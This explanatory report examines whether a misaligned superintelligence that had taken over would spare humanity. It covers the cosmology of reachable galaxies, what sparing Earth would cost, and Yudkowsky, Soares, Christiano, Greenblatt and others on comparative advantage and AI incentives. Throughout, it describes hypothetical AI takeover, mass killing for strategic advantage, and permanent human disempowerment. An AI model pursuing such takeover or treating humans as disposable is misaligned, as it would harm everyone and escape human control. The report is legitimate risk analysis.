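# Would a superintelligence with other goals have resources to spare for humanity?

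## What is the argument from spare resources?

The argument from spare resources is that a very powerful AI would keep humanity alive if it cared about people even slightly, even once it no longer needed anyone's permission to act. This is supposed to follow because the universe within its reach is so large that keeping people alive would take almost none of its resources. Researchers who work on the risks of AI have debated this claim since about 2022, mostly in online essays and their comment threads. Some people treat it as a reason not to worry, but most of the researchers who defend it still regard an AI takeover as a disaster.

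Proponents of the argument from spare resources find it hard to believe that a superintelligence would refuse humanity the tiny share of its resources needed to survive. An AI that controlled the Sun could capture all of its energy by building a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors surrounding the star. Earth would then freeze in the shell's shadow. But Earth covers less than a billionth of the sky as seen from the Sun, so the AI could leave a gap just wide enough for Earth's daylight and lose less than a billionth of its energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that a billionth is still more than nothing, and that an AI with no interest in Earth would get nothing in return. He compares the request to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.

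Yudkowsky criticizes a slightly different argument, which he attributes to people who want AI development to go faster: the Solar System is big, so the AI will leave Earth alone. The argument from spare resources also assumes that the AI cares a little about humanity. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity could easily do so, but he denies that anyone knows how to make an AI want that. He also complains that his opponents switch between arguments. When told that an AI won't give up sunlight for no reason, they reply that it will love people as a parent does, and when told that it won't love people, they reply that the Solar System is large. This complaint is fair, and it is a good reason to examine the argument one premise at a time.

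### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans, individually and collectively, at nearly every intellectual task. None exists yet. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ to any degree from those its developers intended. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers only extreme cases, in which AIs go egregiously against their developers' intentions and no other group of humans controls them.

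Takeover means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over Earth's future without human consent. Greenblatt excludes cases in which the AIs buy their power from humans and largely keep their side of the deal. That seems right, because those humans would be relying on the deal rather than on the AIs' generosity.

Reachable resources are the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use. Many writers call them the cosmic endowment, and *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, explains the term in much the same way. These resources are limited because the universe is expanding, which keeps moving distant galaxies out of reach of any probe, so a civilisation that sets out later can reach fewer of them. An AI that spares humanity therefore mainly loses time, since taking care not to wreck Earth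 while it builds its industry will make it start expanding a little later.

In this report, an AI "cares" about something if its goals give that thing weight when it chooses between actions, whether or not it feels anything.

### Indifferent, slightly caring and hostile AIs

An indifferent AI gives no weight to what happens to humans. The argument from spare resources doesn't protect people from such an AI, because the AI would have no reason to give up even a tiny amount of resources for them. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses only this case in his short essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He says the AI can harvest both the Sun and the living matter on Earth instead of choosing between them. It would also have a reason to remove people who had just built one superintelligence and might build another. Bostrom made a similar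 point in a Noema interview, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, using his example of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. Humans might switch it off, and then there would be fewer paper clips. Neither man assumes the AI is malicious. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described human deaths as a side effect of an AI using the world for its own ends.

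The argument is about a slightly caring AI, which gives human welfare or human wishes a small positive weight among much larger aims. That weight can be very small. In a reply to Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year. He wrote that most human societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of things, including the good treatment of fictional characters and respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

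A hostile AI gives positive weight to harming or killing humans or other minds, or has reason to carry out threats against them. Abundance makes such an AI more dangerous, because harming everyone on Earth would also take a negligible share of its resources. Christiano's reply allows for this. He argued that with so few resources at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh whatever the AI could gain from Earth's resources. Anyone who thinks a trillionth part of goodwill could save humanity therefore has to consider the effect of equally slight ill will.

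### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Sparing humanity costs a superintelligence a tiny fraction of its reachable resources.
2. The AI gives the survival, welfare or wishes of humans some positive weight.
3. That weight is enough to cover the cost.
4. Nothing else that the AI wants overrides it.
5. So humans keep a share.

The loss in premise 1 is measured as the AI would judge it. Greenblatt estimates it at well under a billionth of what the AIs will eventually hold, assuming that sparing people delays their expansion by about a month. He says the estimate fails if an AI is impatient enough to care more about a month now than about a great deal of matter later, though such an AI would also have less to gain from a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans. It also fails if several AIs are racing one another, because a delay of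 a few days takes almost nothing from the group in the long run, but the AI that delays can lose much of its own share. The loss also depends on what the AI preserves. Uploads (running digital copies of people's brains) would need the fewest resources, living people in shelters would need more, and an intact Earth would need more still.

Premise 2 is false if the AI is indifferent or hostile or, less obviously, if it cares about something that only resembles humanity. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI will care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation, which he does not count as sparing anyone. He thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about actual people, and to keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Christiano replied that preferences form messily, and that there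 are many ways to end up caring a little about the civilisation that created you. The argument could also work without premise 2, because an AI with no concern for humans might still spare them if a third party, such as an alien civilisation, offered it something in return.

Premise 3 can fail because an AI that gives humanity a small weight in its values need not give it a small share of resources. Bostrom uses the round figure of a hundred billion accessible galaxies, a billionth of which is a hundred galaxies. Suppose that an AI's values are linear, meaning that twice the resources always bring twice the value, and that it values humanity's survival as much as fifty galaxies put to its favourite use. If survival requires a hundred galaxies, the AI will give humanity none, rather than half of what it needs. If the AI's main aims are instead satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources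 nearly fulfils them, it gives up little of value by leaving the rest to someone else. Defenders of the argument often use "caring slightly" to mean being willing to give up the billionth, which makes premise 3 true by definition and makes the argument depend entirely on premise 2.

An AI can satisfy the first three premises and still kill people. Premise 4 fails if killing large numbers of people makes the AI's takeover more likely to succeed or its power easier to keep, because a trillionth part of concern for them will not outweigh that advantage. It also fails if the AI has other wishes about humans, such as wanting them to be different. Greenblatt adds that the AI may simply never get round to acting on its concern for humans. Human organisations are bad at pursuing very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. He thinks it unlikely, though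 possible, that an AI in the middle of a vast industrial expansion would be the same.

Greenblatt also estimates about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, from their own values or from outside payment, and about a 20 percent chance that such a motivation would be too weak to prevent mass death from industrial expansion. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 0.68 chance that the motivation exists and is strong enough, which he rounds to 70 percent. A reader who commented beneath his notes found this structure reasonable but put the chance of such a motivation at no more than 10 to 15 percent. These are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The two estimates for premise 2 differ by a factor of about six or more, and much of the wider dispute is also about that premise.

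### Surviving, living well and holding a share

People draw at least three different conclusions from the argument: that some humans survive, that they live well, and that they hold a non-negligible share of the future. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

Two people can expect the same events and still disagree about whether humanity survives them, because they may count different things as death. An AI might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as uploads. Greenblatt does not count an upload as a death if the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection, but he does count it as a death if an AI rewires somebody's brain to approve of the AI. Soares counts more things as death. He finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens,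 but he sees no plausible way for humanity to continue without something he would call dying.

Survivors may not live well. Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one, the AI grants every human wish within a small budget of energy and matter, and humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for it to end. In another, the AI governs people for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s. They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, an essay much more hopeful about survival, also concedes that "preserved" could mean a thriving and largely autonomous humanity, or people whom an AI keeps at bare subsistence while it expands without them.

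Even if humans were safe and comfortable, they might never regain control over more than a tiny part of the future, an outcome known as permanent disempowerment. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* explains that with so small a share of the cosmic endowment, no human could ever grow to the level of the superintelligences in charge. The argument from spare resources does little to rule out this outcome. The AI is supposed to be generous because the gift is tiny, and that reasoning weakens as the gift grows.

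Soares and one commenter disagreed about which conclusion matters most. Soares wrote that he had not thought much about whether humanity ends up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, because either matters so little compared with the loss of the cosmic endowment. The commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so it is misleading to tell them they will almost certainly die if that is not so. Soares doubted that people would still hold those priorities after reflection. The commenter has the stronger argument, at least about how to speak to the public, because a person who hears that everyone will die takes it as a statement about being killed.

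### How the debate developed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set the scale of the discussion and proposed setting aside one galaxy for humans. Haggstrom (2014) quotes and criticises this proposal in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Bostrom was asking what humans should want from an AI that pursued the moral good, not predicting what a misaligned AI would leave them.

In 2022 Soares argued that people should not count on trade with distant agents to secure their survival. Christiano replied to Soares's 2023 essay on the indifferent AI by asking for quantities. He put the gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, and concluded that the question was whether the AI would care enough about humans to give up that much. He still thought an AI takeover about as likely as not to involve billions of deaths, mainly through conflict. Yudkowsky's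 2024 essay showed that the small size of this share gives little reason to expect an AI to spare humans unless it cares about them.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September 2025. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, the chapter addresses why an AI in a big universe wouldn't leave people alone. The supplement on caring a little shifted the dispute from how much an AI cares to what exactly it cares about. The authors do not claim certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the book's title to shouting at a friend who is about to drink poison. Greenblatt's notes, from the same year, describe a range of outcomes rather than only doom or safety. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people then living to die, and he puts the chance of literal extinction at about one in four.

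*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* came after the book and quotes its online material. It tries to avoid relying on premise 2 by arguing that an AI might keep its creators alive as evidence that it can show restraint, if it expects to meet other civilisations or suspects that it is in a simulation. The essay argues only for a conditional and temporary reprieve.

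## How much could an AI reach, and what would sparing humanity cost?

The first premise of the argument from spare resources concerns how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity, and it is the easiest premise to check with numbers. The AI would lose some sunlight and matter, but mainly time. Even a year's delay would reduce everything it could ever reach by only about one part in five billion.

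### Why the reachable universe is finite

Almost all other galaxies are moving away from ours, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Cosmologists explain this by the expansion of space. A distant galaxy keeps getting farther away while a probe travels toward it, and because the expansion is speeding up, the probe gains on it more and more slowly. Some galaxies are already so distant that even light leaving Earth today will never reach them.

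In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates where this limit lies. He measures distances between galaxies as they are today, before space expands further. Light that leaves Earth now can reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away. The sphere within that distance holds about 20 billion galaxies (Ord rounds up from 17.5 billion because the number is uncertain) and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Astronomers can in principle observe galaxies up to 46.4 billion light years away, but less than 5 percent of those are close enough for anyone on Earth to affect.

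Probes travel more slowly than light, so they reach fewer galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate that probes could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 percent and 4.13 billion at 99 percent. Ord's later total is larger partly because he counts out to the limit for light, and partly because he uses a newer estimate with more than twice as many galaxies in the same volume of space. Armstrong and Sandberg let their probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them down. Ord assumes that probes travel in stages and speed up again at each one, so at half the speed of light they would reach about an eighth of his total, or some two billion galaxies. Bostrom's round figure of a hundred billion accessible galaxies is about five times Ord's total.

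The reachable sphere also shrinks, with its radius of about 16.5 billion light years falling by about one light year each year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the sphere loses roughly one part in five billion of its volume annually, or about three galaxies. Ord finds that a civilisation would lose only 0.02 percent of the galaxies by waiting a million years, and 1 percent by waiting 50 million. These percentages are almost the same for any probe that travels faster than 2 percent of the speed of light.

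These numbers depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeping a constant density. Ord says the measurements fit a constant density to within about 10 percent, but he does not regard the matter as settled. If dark energy thinned out fast enough as space expanded, there would be no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies. If it grew denser, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, leaving an AI far less time for its projects. Ord also assumes that the universe contains no other life. Expanding alien civilisations would leave fewer galaxies for an AI from Earth, and it could lose some of those by starting late.

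### Sunlight, matter and time

People discussing how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity tend to confuse three fractions: Earth's share of the Sun's light, the Solar System's share of all reachable matter, and the share of reachable galaxies that an AI loses by starting late.

Earth's share of sunlight takes one line of geometry. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with the area πR², where R is Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres. By the time sunlight gets as far as Earth, it has spread over a sphere with the area 4πd², where d is the distance of 149.6 million kilometres. The disc therefore catches this fraction of the light:

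πR² / 4πd² = ¼ × (6,371 / 149,600,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord's rounded figures agree with this. Earth receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ of the Sun's 4 × 10²⁶ watts, or five parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky uses this fraction in his comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77.

But it is a fraction of one star's light, and an AI that expands into space will have many stars. Ord counts at least 10²¹ within reach, and the Sun has about twice the mass of the average one. Nearly all the matter in the Solar System is in the Sun. So if an AI gave up the Solar System for good once its probes had left, it would lose at most about two parts in 10²¹ of the matter in reachable stars. The true share is probably smaller, since stars make up only a little of the matter in the universe. But Ord notes that 98 percent of all matter is either dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies, which a civilisation may never find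 a way to use.

An AI would lose far more from a delay than from giving up either the sunlight or the matter. Three galaxies pass out of reach each year, which amounts to thousands of stars every second. An AI that started a thousandth of a second late would lose resources worth more to it than the whole Solar System.

Leaving Earth its sunlight would also delay the AI very slightly, because it would have less power for launching probes. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun that powers a launch towards every reachable galaxy. The most energy-intensive of their main designs sends fusion-powered probes at 80 percent of the speed of light, and the launch uses six hours of the Sun's output. Leaving a gap in the swarm for Earth's daylight would add about ten microseconds. This design optimistically assumes that the self-copying machine inside each probe weighs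 only 30 grams. With machines of 500 tonnes, the heaviest they consider, the same launch would take 11,400 years, and the gap would add less than three minutes.

### What a delay costs

Sparing Earth could delay an AI by much more than that, because its first factories and power plants would be on Earth. Christiano makes this point in his reply to Soares. He thinks the by-products of very fast industrial growth are a more likely and much more important threat to Earth's climate than a shell around the Sun. To keep the planet habitable, an AI would have to limit its industry there until it had built enough elsewhere.

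A superintelligence could build on Mercury, for example. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines take the planet apart and turn it into solar collectors, and each new collector powers more mining. Starting with one square kilometre of solar panels, the machines finish in 31 years and remove most of Mercury's mass in the last four.

With this kind of growth, holding back on Earth also need not cause a long delay. Suppose an AI gives up Earth as a building site and has to start in space with a thousandth of the industry it would otherwise have had. It catches up after ten doublings. As an illustration, that takes a month if its industry doubles every three days, and about a year if it doubles every five weeks.

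Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. He adds that the views of Soares and Yudkowsky, who expect an AI's power to grow extremely fast, imply a delay of hours or days. If so, those most worried about a sudden takeover should also expect sparing humanity to cause the shortest delay. Greenblatt similarly estimates a delay of about a month and thinks it would very likely be under a year.

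Ord's rate of loss turns these delays into shares of the reachable universe:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 in 44 trillion | 0.0003 |
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 0.008 |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| Five years | 1 in 1 billion | 15 |

Christiano's range for what an AI gains by killing humans is a trillionth to a billionth of its resources. By this conversion, that corresponds to a delay of about two days to five years. His own guess of a month falls well inside that range.

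The guesses about the delay are rough. Neither man derives his figure, and Christiano says the answer depends a lot on how AI-driven growth unfolds. Converting a delay into lost galaxies is much more certain, because it depends only on cosmology. Sparing Earth would have to delay the AI's expansion by 5,000 years for the AI to lose even a millionth of its resources, so the premise would hold even if the guesses were far too low.

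Sparing Earth might not delay the expansion at all. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, uses the same rate of loss to argue that humanity need not rush into space, because what matters is the proportion lost. In his later paper he adds that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by one part in five billion. A patient AI could apply the same reasoning and spend several years testing probes before it launched any. Sparing Earth during those years would add little delay. An impatient AI, or one racing against others, would lose more by waiting.

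Soares says sparing Earth could also slow an AI down because it would forgo the energy in living things. An AI that burned them could think and build faster, which might let it catch a few more galaxies before they passed out of reach. He recalls that a square metre of living matter holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he has not checked the calculation for years. If he is right, all life on Earth holds about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days. That would supply humanity's present power use for some 450 years, so it might be worth having at the very start. Once the AI had collectors around the Sun, it could gather the same amount in less than half a millisecond. Christiano calls the gain from burning the biosphere a rounding error compared with what the AI would lose by going slowly enough to keep Earth habitable.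 On these figures he is right, at least for an AI that can quickly build in space.

### An intact Earth, shelters and uploads

The price depends on what the AI tries to keep, and an intact Earth is the most expensive option.

To keep Earth intact, the AI has to leave a gap for sunlight and stop its industry from ruining the oceans, the climate and the living world. Nearly all of the loss to the AI comes from the delay, and Greenblatt thinks that even this option would probably take less than a billionth of its resources. The AI might also have to give up most of the Sun. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions proposals to lift matter out of a star and fuse it in power plants, which would capture far more of the star's energy than collecting its light does. An AI that planned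 to do this to the Sun could not spare Earth just by leaving a gap in a shell, because Earth needs the Sun to keep shining much as it does now. Giving up most of the Sun would be a heavy loss for an AI with one star but a trivial one for an AI with 10²¹ stars, so it would matter mainly early on, if the AI needed the extra energy to launch its probes sooner.

Shelters would let the AI ruin the rest of the planet. According to the same page of the supplement, a human body needs about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. This is about four millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth and two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's total output. Supplying that power for a billion years would take roughly the energy the Sun gives off in one minute. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this amount is negligible for an entity that can harvest stars.

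The 800 gigawatts cover only what human bodies use. People in shelters also need food, clean air, water and a bearable temperature, and growing 100 watts' worth of food takes much more than 100 watts of light. But even a thousand times as much power would be only two parts in a trillion of the Sun's output. Time is again the more serious constraint. The shelters would have to be ready before the climate failed, while the AI's industry was still small and it had other urgent uses for its machines. It could save time by sheltering a few thousand people instead of 8 billion, in which case humanity would survive but almost everyone would die.

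Greenblatt suggests that uploads alone would take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, or possibly less. Storage would take up almost no room. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a record of the connections in one human brain would fill about 100 terabytes, and that a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom could hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. At that density, records of all 8 billion people would fit into about 130 grams of diamond. At the density of DNA, which already exists, they would weigh about seven kilograms. Nobody knows how to scan a living brain in this way, or whether a map of its connections would be enough to recreate the person, and some people would not count being uploaded as survival. If uploading is possible, the AI would need time to scan everyone, but it could store the records and wait to run them until its probes had left.

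All three options would take further resources, because the AI would want to stop the survivors from building a rival superintelligence. Soares thinks that taking people apart would be much easier than monitoring them closely enough. Christiano answers that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the risk of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion, using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter beneath the essay suggested giving every person several superintelligent guards, and estimated that the guards would not need much power compared with the people they watched. Soares's point is stronger early in a takeover, when the AI is weak and could use the guard machines elsewhere. It has little force once the AI runs the whole Solar System.

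All these estimates also assume that the population stays about the same. If it grew by 1 percent a year, human bodies would need the Sun's entire energy output after about 3,400 years. An AI that wanted to keep humanity's share of resources negligible would therefore have to limit how many people there were, or at least how much of the universe they could use. This is one reason the argument from spare resources is so easy to reconcile with permanent human disempowerment.

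### Counting galaxies and computations

A billionth of the reachable universe is still 15 to 20 galaxies, depending on how one rounds Ord's figures. Even a one-month delay would put a quarter of a galaxy, or at least ten billion stars, out of the AI's reach. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected on these grounds that an AI would give up a very large amount in absolute terms to preserve Earth, even if it is only a billionth of the total. Both the share and the absolute amount are correct measures, and which one guides an AI depends on its values.

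The same disagreement arises on a smaller scale over people's bodies, since an AI could use their matter, and the energy that sustains them, for computing. By one estimate, the AI would give up about 10³⁹ operations for each second that one person lives. That looks huge, but the estimate holds only under special assumptions about energy and temperature.

A human body uses 100 watts. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, called Landauer's limit, which is proportional to temperature. Empty space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, a perfect computer using 100 watts could erase about 4 × 10²⁴ bits a second, which is less than a hundred-trillionth of 10³⁹.

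Ord explains that an AI could compute more with the same energy if it saved that energy for later, because space cools as it expands. To get 10³⁹ erasures out of one second of a body's power, the AI would have to store that energy for around 600 billion years. If it waited 1.4 trillion years, until space stopped cooling at about 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, the theoretical number of erasures would rise to roughly 10⁵⁵. Ord warns that it may be impossible to build hardware that works at temperatures anywhere near that low.

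If an AI turned all the mass of a 70-kilogram person into energy and used it at room temperature, it could erase about 2 × 10³⁹ bits. That is close to the estimate, but the AI could do it only once, so counting this amount for every second of a person's life counts the same matter repeatedly. A computer that avoided erasing bits would not be subject to Landauer's limit and could in principle keep using the same matter. Quantum mechanics would then allow 70 kilograms to perform up to about 4 × 10⁵² operations a second, though no one knows how to build a machine that comes near this. So 10³⁹ operations a second is physically possible, but other assumptions about the AI's technology would support 10²⁵ or 10⁵⁰ equally well.

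None of this changes the fraction of its energy that the AI gives up. Better computers would let it do more with the energy that people use, but they would also increase what it could do with the rest by the same factor. Powering all 8 billion human bodies would still take two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output.

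## Why does abundance not protect people from an indifferent AI?

Abundance makes the gain from taking humanity's share very small, but an AI that doesn't care about humans has no reason to give up even a small gain. Soares and Yudkowsky both build on this point, and their best critics mostly accept it. People could then only hope that the AI would find them useful, or would want too little to interfere with them.

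### The argument from zero weight

Suppose an AI already controls an amount of resources R, humans hold a much smaller amount r, and taking r would cost the AI an effort worth c. Let V(R) be the value the AI gets from its resources. Since it gives humans no weight, it takes their share whenever

V(R + r − c) > V(R)

If more resources always bring the AI at least slightly more value, it takes anything for which r > c, meaning anything worth more than the effort of taking it. This condition doesn't depend on R, the amount the AI already owns, so an AI that owns a trillion times what humans own makes the same choice as one that owns twice as much.

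Diminishing returns don't change this. If V is the logarithm of R, a billionth more resources still raises V, though only by about a billionth. Soares applies the same test to the living matter on Earth, which the AI would use if it held more energy than it took to extract.

The argument fails if the AI would lose more by taking humanity's share than it would gain. It also fails if people who kept their land would produce more for the AI than it could get from the land itself, or if V stops rising at some point because the AI has all it wants.

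### Bernard Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky uses the example of asking Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion only to illustrate that a powerful mind will not, by default, give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. He says the example doesn't mean that Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, and so could someone with far less money. Random generosity wouldn't help either, because Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases of $77, and there are many more things than that to spend it on.

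Rich people do give small sums away, but they give to causes they care about, so their giving is evidence about a slightly caring AI and not about an indifferent one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, enough for 1.3 million gifts of $77. Another wrote that anyone who had predicted that so rich a man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. According to a third reader, an earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates and answered this objection by saying that Gates gives away a great deal, but to causes he has chosen, and he still won't send the money to you. Arnault is still a poor example, because readers have to ignore his actual giving to see the point.

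Some commenters objected that humanity would only be asking to keep what it already has, which is a more sympathetic request than asking for a gift. That difference would probably matter to a human billionaire, but it wouldn't matter to an indifferent AI with full power, because such an AI neither respects ownership nor expects anyone to enforce it.

Another commenter imagined people begging GPT-100, a distant successor to today's models, to spare Earth. GPT-100 asks why they deserve a planet more than GPT-99, GPT-98 and its other predecessors, and points out how little land humans set aside for wild primates. Someone replied that humans are special because they started the process. That could give an AI with some concern for its predecessors a reason to favour humans, but it wouldn't make an indifferent AI care about them.

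### Could taking Earth cost more than it is worth?

One of Yudkowsky's critics in the comments argued that an AI might lose more than it gained by taking people apart for their atoms. People would fight back, the AI would have to overcome the laws and norms that protect them, and other AIs might come to see it as dangerous. It would gain only some atoms that it could easily find elsewhere, so abundance would protect people by making them not worth attacking. Another commenter answered that a superintelligence could secretly prepare a disease or a swarm of microscopic machines and kill everyone before they could respond. The critic thought the world would have built defences against such attacks by then.

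The abundance of resources is a reasonable objection to the idea that an AI would kill people for the atoms in their bodies, but a much weaker objection to the idea that it would ruin the planet they live on. The AI could ruin the planet simply by letting its industry grow, and sparing people would take extra effort.

People might fight back once they saw this happening. Replying to Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that humans are unlikely to die passively from explosive industrial growth unless they lose all their power almost instantly. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. His objection matters for how a takeover would unfold, but an AI that already held effectively all power would face little resistance.

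### Comparative advantage and the horses

An indifferent AI might still keep people around to trade with them. Yudkowsky compares this to a plan to get $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. The plan works only if Arnault values the cookie at more than $77 and has no cheaper way to get one.

People who hope trade will protect humanity usually appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

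| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| For 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| For 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. They swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, so each ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted. Both gain because in the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog benefits both, and here the rate is two. Only the ratios matter, so Sylvania would still gain from trade if Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both.

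Comparative advantage does not guarantee that Sylvania's workers earn enough to live on. Yudkowsky points out that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Charles Dillon explains in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that economists can use the principle to work out who should do which task, but not what anyone will be paid. He notes that a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today. If AI labour is cheap and new AI workers are easy to create, he says, the market wage for human labour should in theory approach zero.

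Horses went through something similar. Suppose a horse does $10 worth of hauling a day and costs $6 to keep. Then a tractor arrives that does the same hauling for $4. Nobody will pay more than $4 for the horse's work, so its owner loses $2 every day he keeps it. The horse still has some job at which it compares least badly with the tractor, but that job doesn't cover the cost of keeping it.

Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) quotes an account that owners sold many draft horses for slaughter after the tractor spread, and that several breeds declined sharply. Dillon reports that the number of horses has fallen by 40 percent worldwide since 1890, and by 90 percent in Europe. A commenter on another essay gave figures for the United States, without a source, of about 20 million horses in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and 6.65 million now. He took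 the partial recovery as a point against Yudkowsky. But Soares says the remaining horses are there because some people like having them around. If so, the recovery shows that a population can be kept alive by those who care about it, and doesn't support the hope that trade would protect humanity.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that Ricardo's theory never applied to horses. Countries in Ricardo's model can refuse to trade and live on what they make themselves, so trade can't leave them worse off than that. Horses had no such choice. The essay imagines an evil version of Ricardo whose model begins with England conquering Portugal. England's dictator would still give every worker the job that produces the most, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted. Dillon, commenting on the essay, says comparative advantage does apply almost everywhere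 but doesn't keep wages up. On either view, comparative advantage wouldn't protect people from an indifferent AI.

Secure ownership would make a difference, though. Suppose a family can produce $10 worth of goods from the sunlight on its land and an AI could produce $77 worth. If the AI must respect the family's ownership, it can rent the land for $40, which leaves both better off even if the family's labour is worthless. If the AI can take the land, it keeps all $77. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but the land could be worth more to them than the trade.

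Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026) argues that because computing power is scarce, machines will specialise and people will keep the work that depends on judgment, physical presence and improvisation. But a superintelligence could build more machines, and human workers use energy and land that those machines could use instead. It would therefore have to compare a person with a machine designed for the same job, not with its own most valuable work. A commenter on the horse essay added that human labour could have negative value once an AI counted the delays, the supervision and the poorer results. He compared it to a toddler's offer to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients.

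In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) defends his earlier essay, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, against the objection that AI will replace workers as engines replaced horses. He argues that engines could replace horses completely, whereas AIs are not perfect substitutes for people, and that people, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive. He adds that people own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things that other people make. These are serious arguments about an economy that humans control, but after a takeover humans would no longer own the AIs. Much of the work in which people might stay irreplaceable, such as sport and companionship, also depends on customers who prefer a human, and an indifferent AI would have no such preference.

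### Thompson's model of a selfish superintelligence

The economist Henry Thompson makes a more formal case for optimism in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He assumes a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, so it seeks the zinc that humans own. He considers four situations, each worse for people than the one before. In the first, governments can still punish the AI for stealing. In the second, they can't, but people can flee to a rival AI that takes less. In the third, a single AI rules everyone. In the last, the AI has only one chance to take anything.

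The third situation is closest to a takeover. In each period, the AI can either seize everything or tax people lightly enough that they keep producing. Let S be what it gets in the period when it seizes everything, s what it can take in each later period, and T what it collects in each period if it taxes. Thompson assumes that S is greater than T and T is greater than s, because people who have lost everything produce less. The AI's patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a unit of zinc next period compared with a unit now. Taxing is at least as good as seizing if

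T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

For example, if S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, the AI will tax when δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It would then behave like a self-interested autocrat who protects his tax base. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, in which the AI would give its human property food, medical care and education whenever that increased output.

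In the last situation, people protect themselves by making only enough zinc for their own needs, which leaves the AI little to steal. If the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance to make more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI is impatient.

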